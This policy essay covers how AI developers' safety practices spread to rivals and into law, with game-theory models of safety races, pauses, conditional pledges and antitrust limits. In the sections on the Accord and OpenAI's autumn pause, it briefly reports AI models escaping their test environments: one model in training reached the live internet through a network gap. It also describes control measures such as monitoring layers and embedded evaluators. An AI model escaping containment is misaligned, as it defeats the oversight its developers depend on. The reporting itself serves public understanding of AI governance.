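Even when all the theory's assumptions hold, people don't judge silence as harshly as they should. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, paired senders with receivers in a laboratory. The sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or leave the message blank. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more for higher ones. In theory, every sender with a number above 1 should reveal it, and receivers should treat a blank as a 1.

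Senders revealed high numbers but often withheld low ones, and many receivers guessed too high when the message was blank. The experimenters also asked both sides what they believed. Receivers' guesses largely matched their beliefs, so their errors came from misjudging which numbers senders were hiding, not just from carelessness. Senders predicted the guesses accurately on average, and those who expected generous guesses withheld more. Receivers became more sceptical when they got repeated feedback about the true numbers.

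The public rarely gets that kind of feedback about AI developers, because the test results a company withholds usually stay unpublished. In the example with a cost of 25, if the public overrates silent developers by just 10 points, the second-best developer stops disclosing, because it gets 50 for silence and 45 for disclosure.

Shoppers seem to make the same mistake. Alan Mathios found in 2000 that before American law required nutrition labels, low-fat salad dressings carried them voluntarily and most fattier ones did not. The fattiest dressings lost sales once they had to carry labels, so shoppers had not fully inferred from the missing labels how much fat those dressings contained.

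Compulsory disclosure can also fail if firms make the information hard to understand. In another experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, *Complex Disclosure*, senders had to report their number truthfully but could make the report harder to work out. They chose complex reports more than half the time, and profited because receivers made mistakes. A developer may have good reasons to publish a long system card, but few customers will find any worrying paragraph in it.

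### The race to the top

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and market forces push others to match them. This depends on people outside the company paying attention to its practices. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

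Recruits can probably judge better than the public what a company's silence about a practice means. AI researchers often have friends at rival companies and can ask about a practice in an interview. Skilled researchers are also scarce, so a company may change a policy to avoid losing a handful of them.

But the evidence about recruits is Amodei's own recollection. He writes of "practice X" without naming a practice, or a company that adopted one after losing a candidate. The publication dates of company policies show that several companies did follow Anthropic, but not that recruits were the reason. TheZvi suspects that some candidates praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would give rivals an exaggerated idea of how much recruits care. A fair test would compare the practices that recruits mentioned with others that were equally easy to adopt but that nobody brought up,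 and only the companies have the records to do that.

Amodei also says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Some public evidence supports this, including the delayed release of Claude in 2022 and the dispute with the Pentagon over military use. These cases show that Anthropic sometimes gives up commercial advantage on principle, but they don't show that its rivals then did the same.

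The main objection is that a safety-minded leader also speeds up the race. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, but he thinks it also lets a company do more to improve its rivals' practices. TheZvi replies that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. He doesn't think the first justifies the second, because even Anthropic's practices seem to him far from adequate.

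Amodei adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works, less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. This weakens the case for leading. If a leading company would keep most of its influence over rivals' practices after falling to second place, it could give up the lead and put less pressure on rivals to hurry. Nobody has measured how much influence it would lose.

The downside of leading also depends on how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic. They were already competing before Anthropic had a product, so it can't be responsible for the whole race. By September 2026, though, Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. When there are only two leaders, it is hard to argue that one puts little pressure on the other.

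### From a safety framework to a statute

Safety frameworks are the best-documented example of one company's practice reaching its rivals and then the law.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a first version of its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework. Days later, 16 companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks of their own |
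| February 2025 | Meta and xAI publish frameworks around the time of the Paris summit, the deadline set in Seoul |
| July 2025 | The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the riskiest models to adopt a framework |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow one |

Anthropic calls its policy the first of its kind, and the dates support this, but the idea was not entirely its own. METR, then called ARC Evals, had been working on it and published an explanation of responsible scaling policies a week after Anthropic's policy appeared. Governments were also pressing companies. Seven American developers had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House that July, and before its November summit the British government asked leading companies to set out their safety policies.

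OpenAI's framework is the easiest to link to Anthropic's. It followed within three months and had the same basic design, with levels of dangerous capability, tests to detect them and safeguards for each level. But when OpenAI announced in October that it was writing such a policy, Anthropic's was already public and the British summit was days away, so either could have prompted it.

Meta and xAI took much longer. They published their frameworks only after promising governments to do so by a certain date, so the promise probably mattered more than Anthropic's example. Still, governments in Seoul could ask for something specific because three developers had already shown what a framework looked like. This resembles the second outcome in the disclosure example, in which a changed expectation leads a company to disclose even though it had preferred to stay silent.

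The laws also had other origins. The EU's AI Act already required rules for the most capable models, and the code explains how to meet them. California's legislature passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53 came from the same senator and relied more on disclosure. Europe and California would probably have regulated frontier AI without Anthropic's policy, but they borrowed the companies' format, in which each developer writes down its own thresholds and safeguards and then has to follow them.

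Amodei wanted a law to keep companies disclosing, and in June 2025 he called for a national transparency standard. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, he argued that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted disclosure policies similar to Anthropic's, but that companies might lose their incentive to disclose as their models became more powerful. Several developers did later weaken their frameworks.

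A law may adopt the format of a company's safety policy without adopting its commitments. TheZvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. A developer could therefore promise less in the document that California can enforce than in its voluntary policy.

Practices from other companies have spread in the same way. In May 2024 OpenAI published a Model Spec, a document describing how it wants its models to behave. In October 2025 Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* proposed a federal law that would require developers of widely used language models to produce such documents, and frontier developers to describe how they test for and reduce risks. In exchange, states would have been barred from passing certain kinds of AI law for three years. A voluntary practice can thus become part of a deal that limits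 other regulation.

### What happened with synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order went through a similar process more slowly. Researchers buy custom DNA online, and someone with bad intentions could try to buy pieces of a dangerous virus. In 2009 five manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. They agreed to compare orders with the sequences of known pathogens and to check who their customers were.

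Competition had already raised the standard that year. Two of the five had first proposed a cheaper, software-only check. A rival group of mostly German firms wanted a human expert to review suspicious orders, and the consortium's protocol eventually included this too. This looks like a race to the top, although over a fairly cheap measure.

The US government issued similar voluntary guidance in 2010. The consortium has estimated that its members account for about 80 per cent of the world's gene-synthesis capacity, but a customer rejected by a member can try one of the remaining companies, which save money and time if they don't screen. In 2024, 14 years after the voluntary guidance, the White House published a framework telling federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen. A new administration ordered a rewrite the following year.

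Wide adoption didn't guarantee that screening worked, either. To test it, researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 filled the order. The researchers knew how to get around the screening, but an attacker might know that too.

Safety frameworks went from one company's policy to a state law in two years, while DNA screening took 15 years to reach a purchasing rule. There are far fewer frontier AI developers than DNA suppliers, and AI gets much more political attention, partly because its failures have been very public. No known attack with mail-order DNA has put similar pressure on Congress. If these differences explain the gap in speed, the first companies to adopt a practice may have more control over what the resulting law says than over when it passes.

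### From the September pledge to the White House Accord

The second sequence took 17 days. At 10 a.m. Eastern time on 12 September 2026, Amodei published his essay on pacing and committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction at 7 p.m. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

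Altman's promise is the clearest case of copying in either sequence. He called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and wrote that "we will do the same", according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development* (2026). Anthropic's pledge was the model for both the access and the wording. It probably also affected the timing, since OpenAI is unlikely to have announced the same idea independently within three hours.

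OpenAI might have done something similar without the pledge, though. Altman said the company had been discussing pacing for weeks, and it had already let METR and Redwood Research investigate its July breach when Amodei made his pledge. Amodei gave the breach as one of his two reasons for writing, along with AI's growing role in building its successors. The breach therefore contributed to both his pledge and the support for it.

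Other pressures had been building all summer. In June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) recount in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that both restrictions ended within weeks after informal talks. They also note that Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had praised Hassabis's proposal for a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees American brokers. By September, then, the leading executives already agreed that there should be some kind of outside checking.

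On 9 September an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of acting irresponsibly, which helped bring fears about AI into the mainstream, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. With the midterm elections less than two months away, legislators were asking the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to halt the most advanced development. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

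The Accord asks each company to set up four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes in full:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and are supposed to keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
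3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time, and said they would carry them out regardless.

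The clause on hacking very likely came from the summer's incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects it to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond test environments. The third layer is closer to the September pledge, and Amodei has said the Accord advocates steps similar to Anthropic's. But outside evaluation was already common, and the Accord left out most of what made the pledge new. It does not require evaluators to work inside a company or have an employee's access.

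Business Standard reports that the Accord also has no legal force, names no common auditor and sets no testing method. None of its four layers requires a company to publish what an evaluator finds. An evaluator must assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". That test doesn't cover whether the controls are adequate, so a developer with modest safeguards could pass as easily as one with strict safeguards.

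The Accord's biggest omission is pacing, the subject of Amodei's essay. Trump had rejected calls to slow down, saying the United States must stay ahead of China. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

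Anthropic's pledge probably caused OpenAI's and may have helped get outside evaluators included in the Accord. It is much less likely to have caused the Accord itself, because the White House had its own reasons to respond to the incidents before an election. The part of Amodei's plan that would have demanded the most of companies did not spread. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk soon added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

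### What Amodei asked Congress to require

On 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for federal legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing about them. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) is hostile to the plan but gives its legal details, and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes most of the voluntary steps.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic has done so far |
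|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess new frontier models before training them or using them internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents | Begun to assess the risks of internal training and use |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed outsiders test for the gravest risks, and the government can block training, internal use or release | Invited outside reviews, though no reviewer can block a model |
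| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier company admits evaluators from the government or a licensed organisation | Given six METR employees employee-like access |
| Limit on self-improvement | Companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency can extend the wait | Adopted a trial wait of 14 days, which exempts safety work |
| Pacing | An agency sets capability thresholds and blocks models that cross them without adequate safeguards | Delayed training of its next model by at least six weeks and put general release of new frontier models on hold |

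The fourth principle addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves with little or no human involvement. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would give people time to study a new model before it helped build the next one.

Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter as long as the shortest one Amodei wants in law. The difference isn't necessarily hypocritical, because a company that waits alone loses ground to rivals that don't, whereas a legal wait would hold back all American developers. In a related argument for legislation, Amodei says a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments could be enough to endanger the public.

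The six-week delay is the greatest sacrifice among the voluntary steps. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It said it wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are due to follow. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

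Voluntary trials of these measures could give lawmakers useful information. A 14-day wait, for example, will show which research stops, how often staff ask for exceptions and whether evaluators learn anything in that time. It will reveal less about a rival that resents the rule and might describe ordinary capability research as safety work. Tests of verification equipment at a friendly company have the same limitation.

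Some safety researchers think the plan is too weak even if Congress adopts all of it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI as saying that nothing in the plan would prevent AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that regulators can't yet reliably judge how dangerous a model will become, so companies might carry on much as before, with official approval. A legal mandate wouldn't close this scientific gap, which also limits what METR can certify at Anthropic.

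### Whether the first mover writes the rules for itself

Lawmakers who want to regulate a new technology look at companies that have already tried to control it. This gives the first mover influence over the rules, which it may use to burden competitors or protect itself. When an industry bends regulation to its own interests, economists call it regulatory capture, an idea George Stigler set out in 1971.

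A law that imposes fixed costs weighs more heavily on small companies than on large ones. Suppose licences, audits and resident evaluators cost a company $20 million a year. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion, but half the revenue of a company with sales of $40 million. If the larger company already pays for these things voluntarily, a law requiring them adds almost nothing to its costs.

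Sacks has made this charge against Anthropic for more than a year. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he accused the company in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he compared the approval body that Amodei and Hassabis favoured to a motor-vehicle office where AI models would queue for tests. When Amodei published his plan in November, Sacks objected that its fixed costs would suit large developers with a single family of models but not the many small custom models that businesses use, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

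His best evidence is a bill that Anthropic drafted and circulated in Congress in October. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the bill would have treated any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) as a frontier model. Hot Air reproduces the complaint that current frontier models use about 100 times as many, or 10^27, and that California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26. A threshold that low would probably cover more small companies every year as computing gets cheaper.

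Amodei replies that the regulation Anthropic has supported applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. The threshold in the October draft doesn't fit that description well. Safety advocates make a better case for a low threshold. They argue that smaller models can also be dangerous, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. That justifies testing such models for particular dangers, but not giving every startup a resident evaluator. California reduces the problem by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

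Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI makes the opposite complaint, that Anthropic's lobbying would leave Anthropic too free. He agrees with many of the November proposals, but he says the October draft is the only federal bill Anthropic has supported, and that it would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the draft would have let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

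The two complaints are compatible. A first mover that wanted to shape the law to its advantage would favour both routine duties that reach many competitors and a veto the government could seldom use. The October draft fits this pattern closely, whatever Anthropic intended. The November plan fits it much less well. A 60-day wait would constrain Anthropic far more than its own 14-day wait does, and Amodei now wants federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies that comply with the new rules to stay liable for harm they carelessly cause.

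In September, Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their proposals were "just another bid for regulatory capture". Anthropic's delay meets part of that challenge. Critics on social media have suggested that the company missed its schedule and presented the failure as restraint. METR could help settle this, since its staff at Anthropic may be able to see whether the company was ready to start training in November.

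The risk of capture also depends on who drafts the law. Independent experts wrote the EU code after consulting about a thousand participants, including AI companies, and California's legislature could draw on a report by a panel of academics. Both could learn from Anthropic's framework without having Anthropic write the text. Bullock suggests a direct test of the company's intentions, in which someone else drafts the strong bill that Amodei's essay describes and Anthropic then says publicly whether it supports the bill.

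## How many developers must take part

A law like the one Amodei wants would bind every American frontier developer. Until Congress passes one, only volunteers will take part, and whether a few are enough depends on the measure. A developer that repairs its security makes its own accidents less likely whatever its rivals do. But a developer that slows down to give safety research more time achieves much less if a rival at the same level continues, because the rival will build the dangerous model about as soon as the first developer would have.

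### A race with optional pledges

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between two developers for a large prize. In each round, a developer either follows safety precautions, which cost money, or ignores them and moves faster. The two also share some income each round in proportion to their speed. The faster developer wins the prize, and they split it if they tie. A developer that always ignores the precautions runs a fixed risk of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

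In the researchers' examples, the prize is worth 10,000, a safe developer needs 100 rounds to reach it, and an unsafe one moves 1.5 times as fast. Income is 4 a round and precautions cost 1. If the risk of disaster is 60 per cent, a developer's average payoff per round is as follows.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 61 | 30.8 |

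Two safe developers each get half the prize, or 50 a round, plus 2 in income, minus 1 for precautions, for a total of 51. An unsafe developer facing a safe one would get about 152 a round, but with a 60 per cent risk of losing it, the expected payoff is about 61. Because this is more than 51, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If the risk rises to 70 per cent, the expected payoff falls to about 46 and the race becomes an assurance game.

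The 100 developers in the model race in pairs and choose their conduct mostly by copying whoever is doing better, though they occasionally try something else at random. When the risk of disaster is above 78 per cent, most of them settle on safe conduct. Between 33 and 78 per cent, they would all earn more if everyone were safe, but copying leads them to unsafe conduct. Below 33 per cent, they earn more if everyone is unsafe, which counts in the model as the best outcome for society.

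That last judgement is hard to accept for frontier AI, because the model measures social welfare by the racers' average payoff and so leaves out harm to everyone else. A company might accept a 30 per cent chance of losing its winnings, but the public would have good reason to object if the disaster could harm them too.

Han, Pereira and colleagues also let developers play tit-for-tat, starting with a safe round. Adding this strategy did not change the boundaries in short races, presumably because one slow round is enough to lose the prize. Safe and tit-for-tat developers did much better in long races, where income earned during the race matters more than the prize. Reciprocity may therefore be least useful when developers believe the finish is near.

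*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which developers can pledge beforehand to be safe. A pledge takes effect only if both sides make it, and making it slightly reduces a developer's payoff each round. The model has five strategies.

| Strategy | Makes the pledge? | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | No | Safe against everyone |
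| Open racer | No | Unsafe against everyone |
| Cheat | Yes | Unsafe anyway |
| Pledger | Yes | Safe if the rival pledges too, otherwise unsafe |
| Enforcer | Yes | Like the pledger, but also punishes cheats |

Punishment slows a cheat from a speed of 1.5 to 0.5 in the main examples, and it also slows the enforcer. In another version, an outside institution does the punishing, so no developer acts as an enforcer.

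Open racers dominate when the risk is low, enforcers in the lower part of the dilemma range, and developers who are always safe when the risk is higher. The system works less well if punishing a cheat slows the enforcer as much as the cheat, because some cheats then survive. It still does better than a rule that punishes all unsafe conduct, whether or not the developer made a pledge. If punishing slows the punisher only a little, such a rule also stops racing at low risk, where racing is the better outcome in the model. If it slows the punisher a lot, much unsafe conduct continues in the dilemma range.

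The payoffs at a risk of 60 per cent help explain why pledges spread. An enforcer gets 51 against another enforcer, less the cost of pledging. Against an open racer it races too, and both get 30.8. If pledging costs 1 a round and there are no cheats, it is worthwhile once about one rival in 20 is willing to pledge. A few adopters are enough to start with, but only because none of them stays safe alone, which would yield 0.6 against an open racer.

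Real developers differ from the simulated ones in several ways. More than two of them race at once, and Han and colleagues left pledges among larger groups to later work. The simulated developers start even, so none has a lead to give up. They also find out when a rival breaks its pledge and can slow it down, which no AI company can lawfully do by itself. The researchers suggest damaging the violator's public reputation or using legal contracts instead. The model is better evidence for making pledges conditional than for requiring any particular number of participants.

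### When the risk moves elsewhere

The model also omits customers, who can leave a cautious developer for a less cautious one. Suppose adopters of a safety measure account for 60 per cent of AI activity, and the measure halves their rate of risk from 1 to 0.5. Non-adopters account for the other 40 per cent and have a rate of 2. If no customers switch, total risk falls from 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 to 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.1.

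Each percentage point of activity that then moves to non-adopters adds 0.015 to total risk, the difference between their rate and the adopters' new one. After 20 points have moved, adopters have 40 per cent of activity and non-adopters 60 per cent, and total risk is back at its original 1.4, even though the measure still works at every company that adopted it.

| Adopters' share at the start | Non-adopters' rate | Total risk before | Total risk after, if nobody moves | Shift that cancels the gain |
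|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 20 points |
| 90% | 2 | 1.1 | 0.65 | 30 points |
| 60% | 4 | 2.2 | 1.9 | About 9 points |
| 60% | 1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | All 60 points |

Displacement can make things worse than before only if the non-adopters are more dangerous than the adopters used to be. If they are much more dangerous, a small shift is enough. The figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real rates. Adding up risk this way works better for frequent, limited harms such as fraud than for a catastrophe that a single model could cause, where the conduct of the most reckless capable developer may matter far more than its market share.

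How many customers switch to a competitor depends on what they notice. A rejected DNA order can send a customer to another supplier, and a delayed release gives customers a much better reason to leave than a safeguard that doesn't change the product or its price. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitoring of its models uses extra computing equal to about 20 per cent of the work it monitors. OpenAI will pay for this itself rather than bill customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, which should limit how many leave.

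### Spending a lead

A developer that is ahead can delay somewhat without losing its lead. If its nearest rival is 12 weeks behind, a six-week pause leaves it six weeks ahead, but a second would use up the rest of the lead. Smaller, recurring delays can also use up a lead. If a safeguard makes each ten-week computing project take 12 weeks and the developer can't add chips, six such projects use up a 12-week lead.

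Anthropic is trying to use a lead in this way by postponing its next pretraining run. The effective delay is probably shorter than the six weeks it announced. Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). He has also said that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security by January.

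The same delay leaves a developer further behind when progress is faster. If capability on some measure doubles every 24 weeks, a developer six weeks behind has about 84 per cent of the leader's capability. If it doubles every eight weeks, the same developer has about 59 per cent. A leader therefore has a reason to pause early, before AI does much of the work of improving AI, although the evidence that a pause is needed will be weaker then.

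More participants make a longer delay possible, but the limit depends on how far the leader is ahead of the nearest developer that isn't taking part. Suppose developer A leads, with B 12 weeks behind, C 16 weeks behind and D 36 weeks behind. Alone, A can wait just under 12 weeks before B overtakes it. If B waits too, the limit rises by four weeks to 16, and if C also joins, it rises by another 20 to 36. The number of signatories can therefore be a misleading guide to how long they can wait.

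Amodei applies the same reasoning to countries. Berkowitz quotes him as writing that the American lead over authoritarian governments, chiefly China's, limits how far democracies can slow down. That limit would apply even if every American frontier developer joined a pledge, but it is no reason for them to refuse a short pause that would use only part of the lead.

By contrast, a laggard that pauses alone falls further behind without delaying the most dangerous models, because the leader carries on. It can help more by promising not to overtake a leader that pauses, because in Roussel and colleagues' Subversion region the leader's restraint tempts the laggard to race. OpenAI made a similar promise in its 2018 charter. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start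 helping.

Laggards can also admit inspectors or publish their test results, and neither takes much time away from development. A leader has more secrets to protect, but its example probably puts more pressure on the others. The leader is therefore usually the best developer to go first on a pause, but a well-regarded laggard could go first on inspection.

### OpenAI's pause in the autumn of 2026

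OpenAI paused twice within two months, which gives some evidence of how rivals respond. On 18 August, it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run of that kind remained on hold. Days earlier, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). So Anthropic, the closest rival, did not follow, though it may have been right about its own safeguards, in which case matching OpenAI's pause would have achieved little.

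The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a model in training that was supposed to have no access to the live internet found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI first stopped that training run, then all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. OpenAI said its argument for the safety of the run had assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet. It would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system further by attacking it, and it decided not to resume training the model involved.

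While training was paused, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

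The pause lasted 11 days from the incident, and less for the work that OpenAI stopped later. Rivals kept launching products. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, during the pause, and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 7 October. Google announced a workplace agent the next day. Companies prepare launches well in advance, so these dates don't show that anyone sped up to take advantage of OpenAI. There is also no sign in them that anyone slowed down, although the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had endorsed pacing that same month.

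In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI said the September pause had put it at a real disadvantage against competitors, and that it had paused without knowing what standards they were following. The disadvantage is believable, but the pause lasted 11 days, which is short compared with the few months that usually separate leading American developers. OpenAI also benefited by fixing flaws that could have caused another breach. A company that cared only about its own liability might have paused too, so the pause is weak evidence of OpenAI's intentions, but it is better evidence that a frontier developer can stop for a week or two without waiting for others.

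It is less clear how long a developer can keep this up. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's new safety requirements slow its releases and that it held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Repeated delays could cost far more than the September pause, and OpenAI now wants shared standards so that careful companies aren't at a disadvantage.

### Promises that depend on others

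A developer can make a conditional commitment instead of acting alone. In a matching pledge, it might promise that once a named rival commits to waiting 30 days before using a new model internally, it will do the same. This protects it from exploitation if it can check what the rival does. But the pledge is not a costly signal until the rival accepts it, and if every developer waits for another to go first, no commitment takes effect.

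Arranging and checking a matching pledge takes work. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) reports that commitments can sustain a lot of cooperation if the benefit justifies the cost of arranging them, especially when the parties share that cost. For AI developers, this could mean jointly paying an evaluator to work at each company.

Under a minimum-participation clause, a promise takes effect only when enough developers have signed. Suppose there are five equal developers. Each one that slows down loses 3 and produces a safety benefit of 1 for all five, including itself. If *k* developers slow down, each of them gets *k* − 3 and each of the others gets *k*, so a developer that slows down alone gets −2.

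Now suppose the promise takes effect only once four developers have signed. If three have already signed, the fourth gets 1 by joining and nothing by refusing, so it joins. None of the four wants to leave, because that would end the arrangement. The fifth gets 4 by staying out and only 2 by joining, so it stays out. If all five must sign, nobody can free-ride and each gets 2, but any one developer can block the deal. If each developer has an independent 80 per cent chance of being willing to join, there is a 33 per cent chance that all five are willing and a 74 per cent chance that at least four are.

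Treaties have set both high and low thresholds for taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 required ratification by 44 named states and has still not entered into force. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications, as long as those countries accounted for two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the ozone-damaging substances it covered. It took effect in 1989, less than 16 months after governments adopted it. A similar clause for AI could require a share of frontier computing power instead of a number of companies, though a small developer close to the frontier could still undermine a pause.

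Some safety frameworks already contain the opposite kind of condition, which relaxes a promise if rivals don't follow. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying that it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to keep its own safeguards at "a level more protective" (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025), and said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, says that the Preparedness Framework remains in use. But OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was revising the Preparedness Framework, so the clause may change.

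Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework says that some safeguards benefit society much less unless all relevant developers adopt them, and that the company's own adoption may depend on whether others do the same. In its 2026 revision, Anthropic also made some of its promises depend on its rivals.

Such clauses openly account for competition, and a promise with a stated exception may last longer than an absolute one that a company abandons under pressure. But OpenAI's trigger is badly suited to building trust, because one careless release can set it off even if every other developer has behaved well, and OpenAI decides what counts as comparable. In the evolutionary model, an enforcer punishes the cheat by slowing it down, whereas a developer that weakens its own safeguards adds to the risk everyone faces. A better clause would tighten safeguards when rivals match them and allow exceptions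 only after an outside evaluator had confirmed the trigger.

### The antitrust limits

A company can lawfully slow down by itself, but agreeing with competitors to slow down is legally risky. American courts usually treat an agreement among competitors to limit output as illegal in itself, while they judge joint technical standards by their effects on competition. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would endanger the public. The court held that competitors can't justify such a ban by claiming that competition itself is unsafe.

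European law can also apply to agreements to hold back technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike that agreement, which made products worse for the public, a pause in AI might make them safer. But companies would have to persuade a regulator or court of the difference, possibly after they had already paused.

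Even a public offer to match a rival carries some antitrust risk. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, of inviting its main competitor to collude. It cited a call with investors in which Valassis's chief executive explained when the company would and would not compete for the rival's customers. An enforcer who doubts the safety reasons could see a similar invitation in a developer's promise to delay a model if two named rivals do the same. The law therefore makes it easier for a developer to act alone than to make the conditional offers that would protect it from exploitation.

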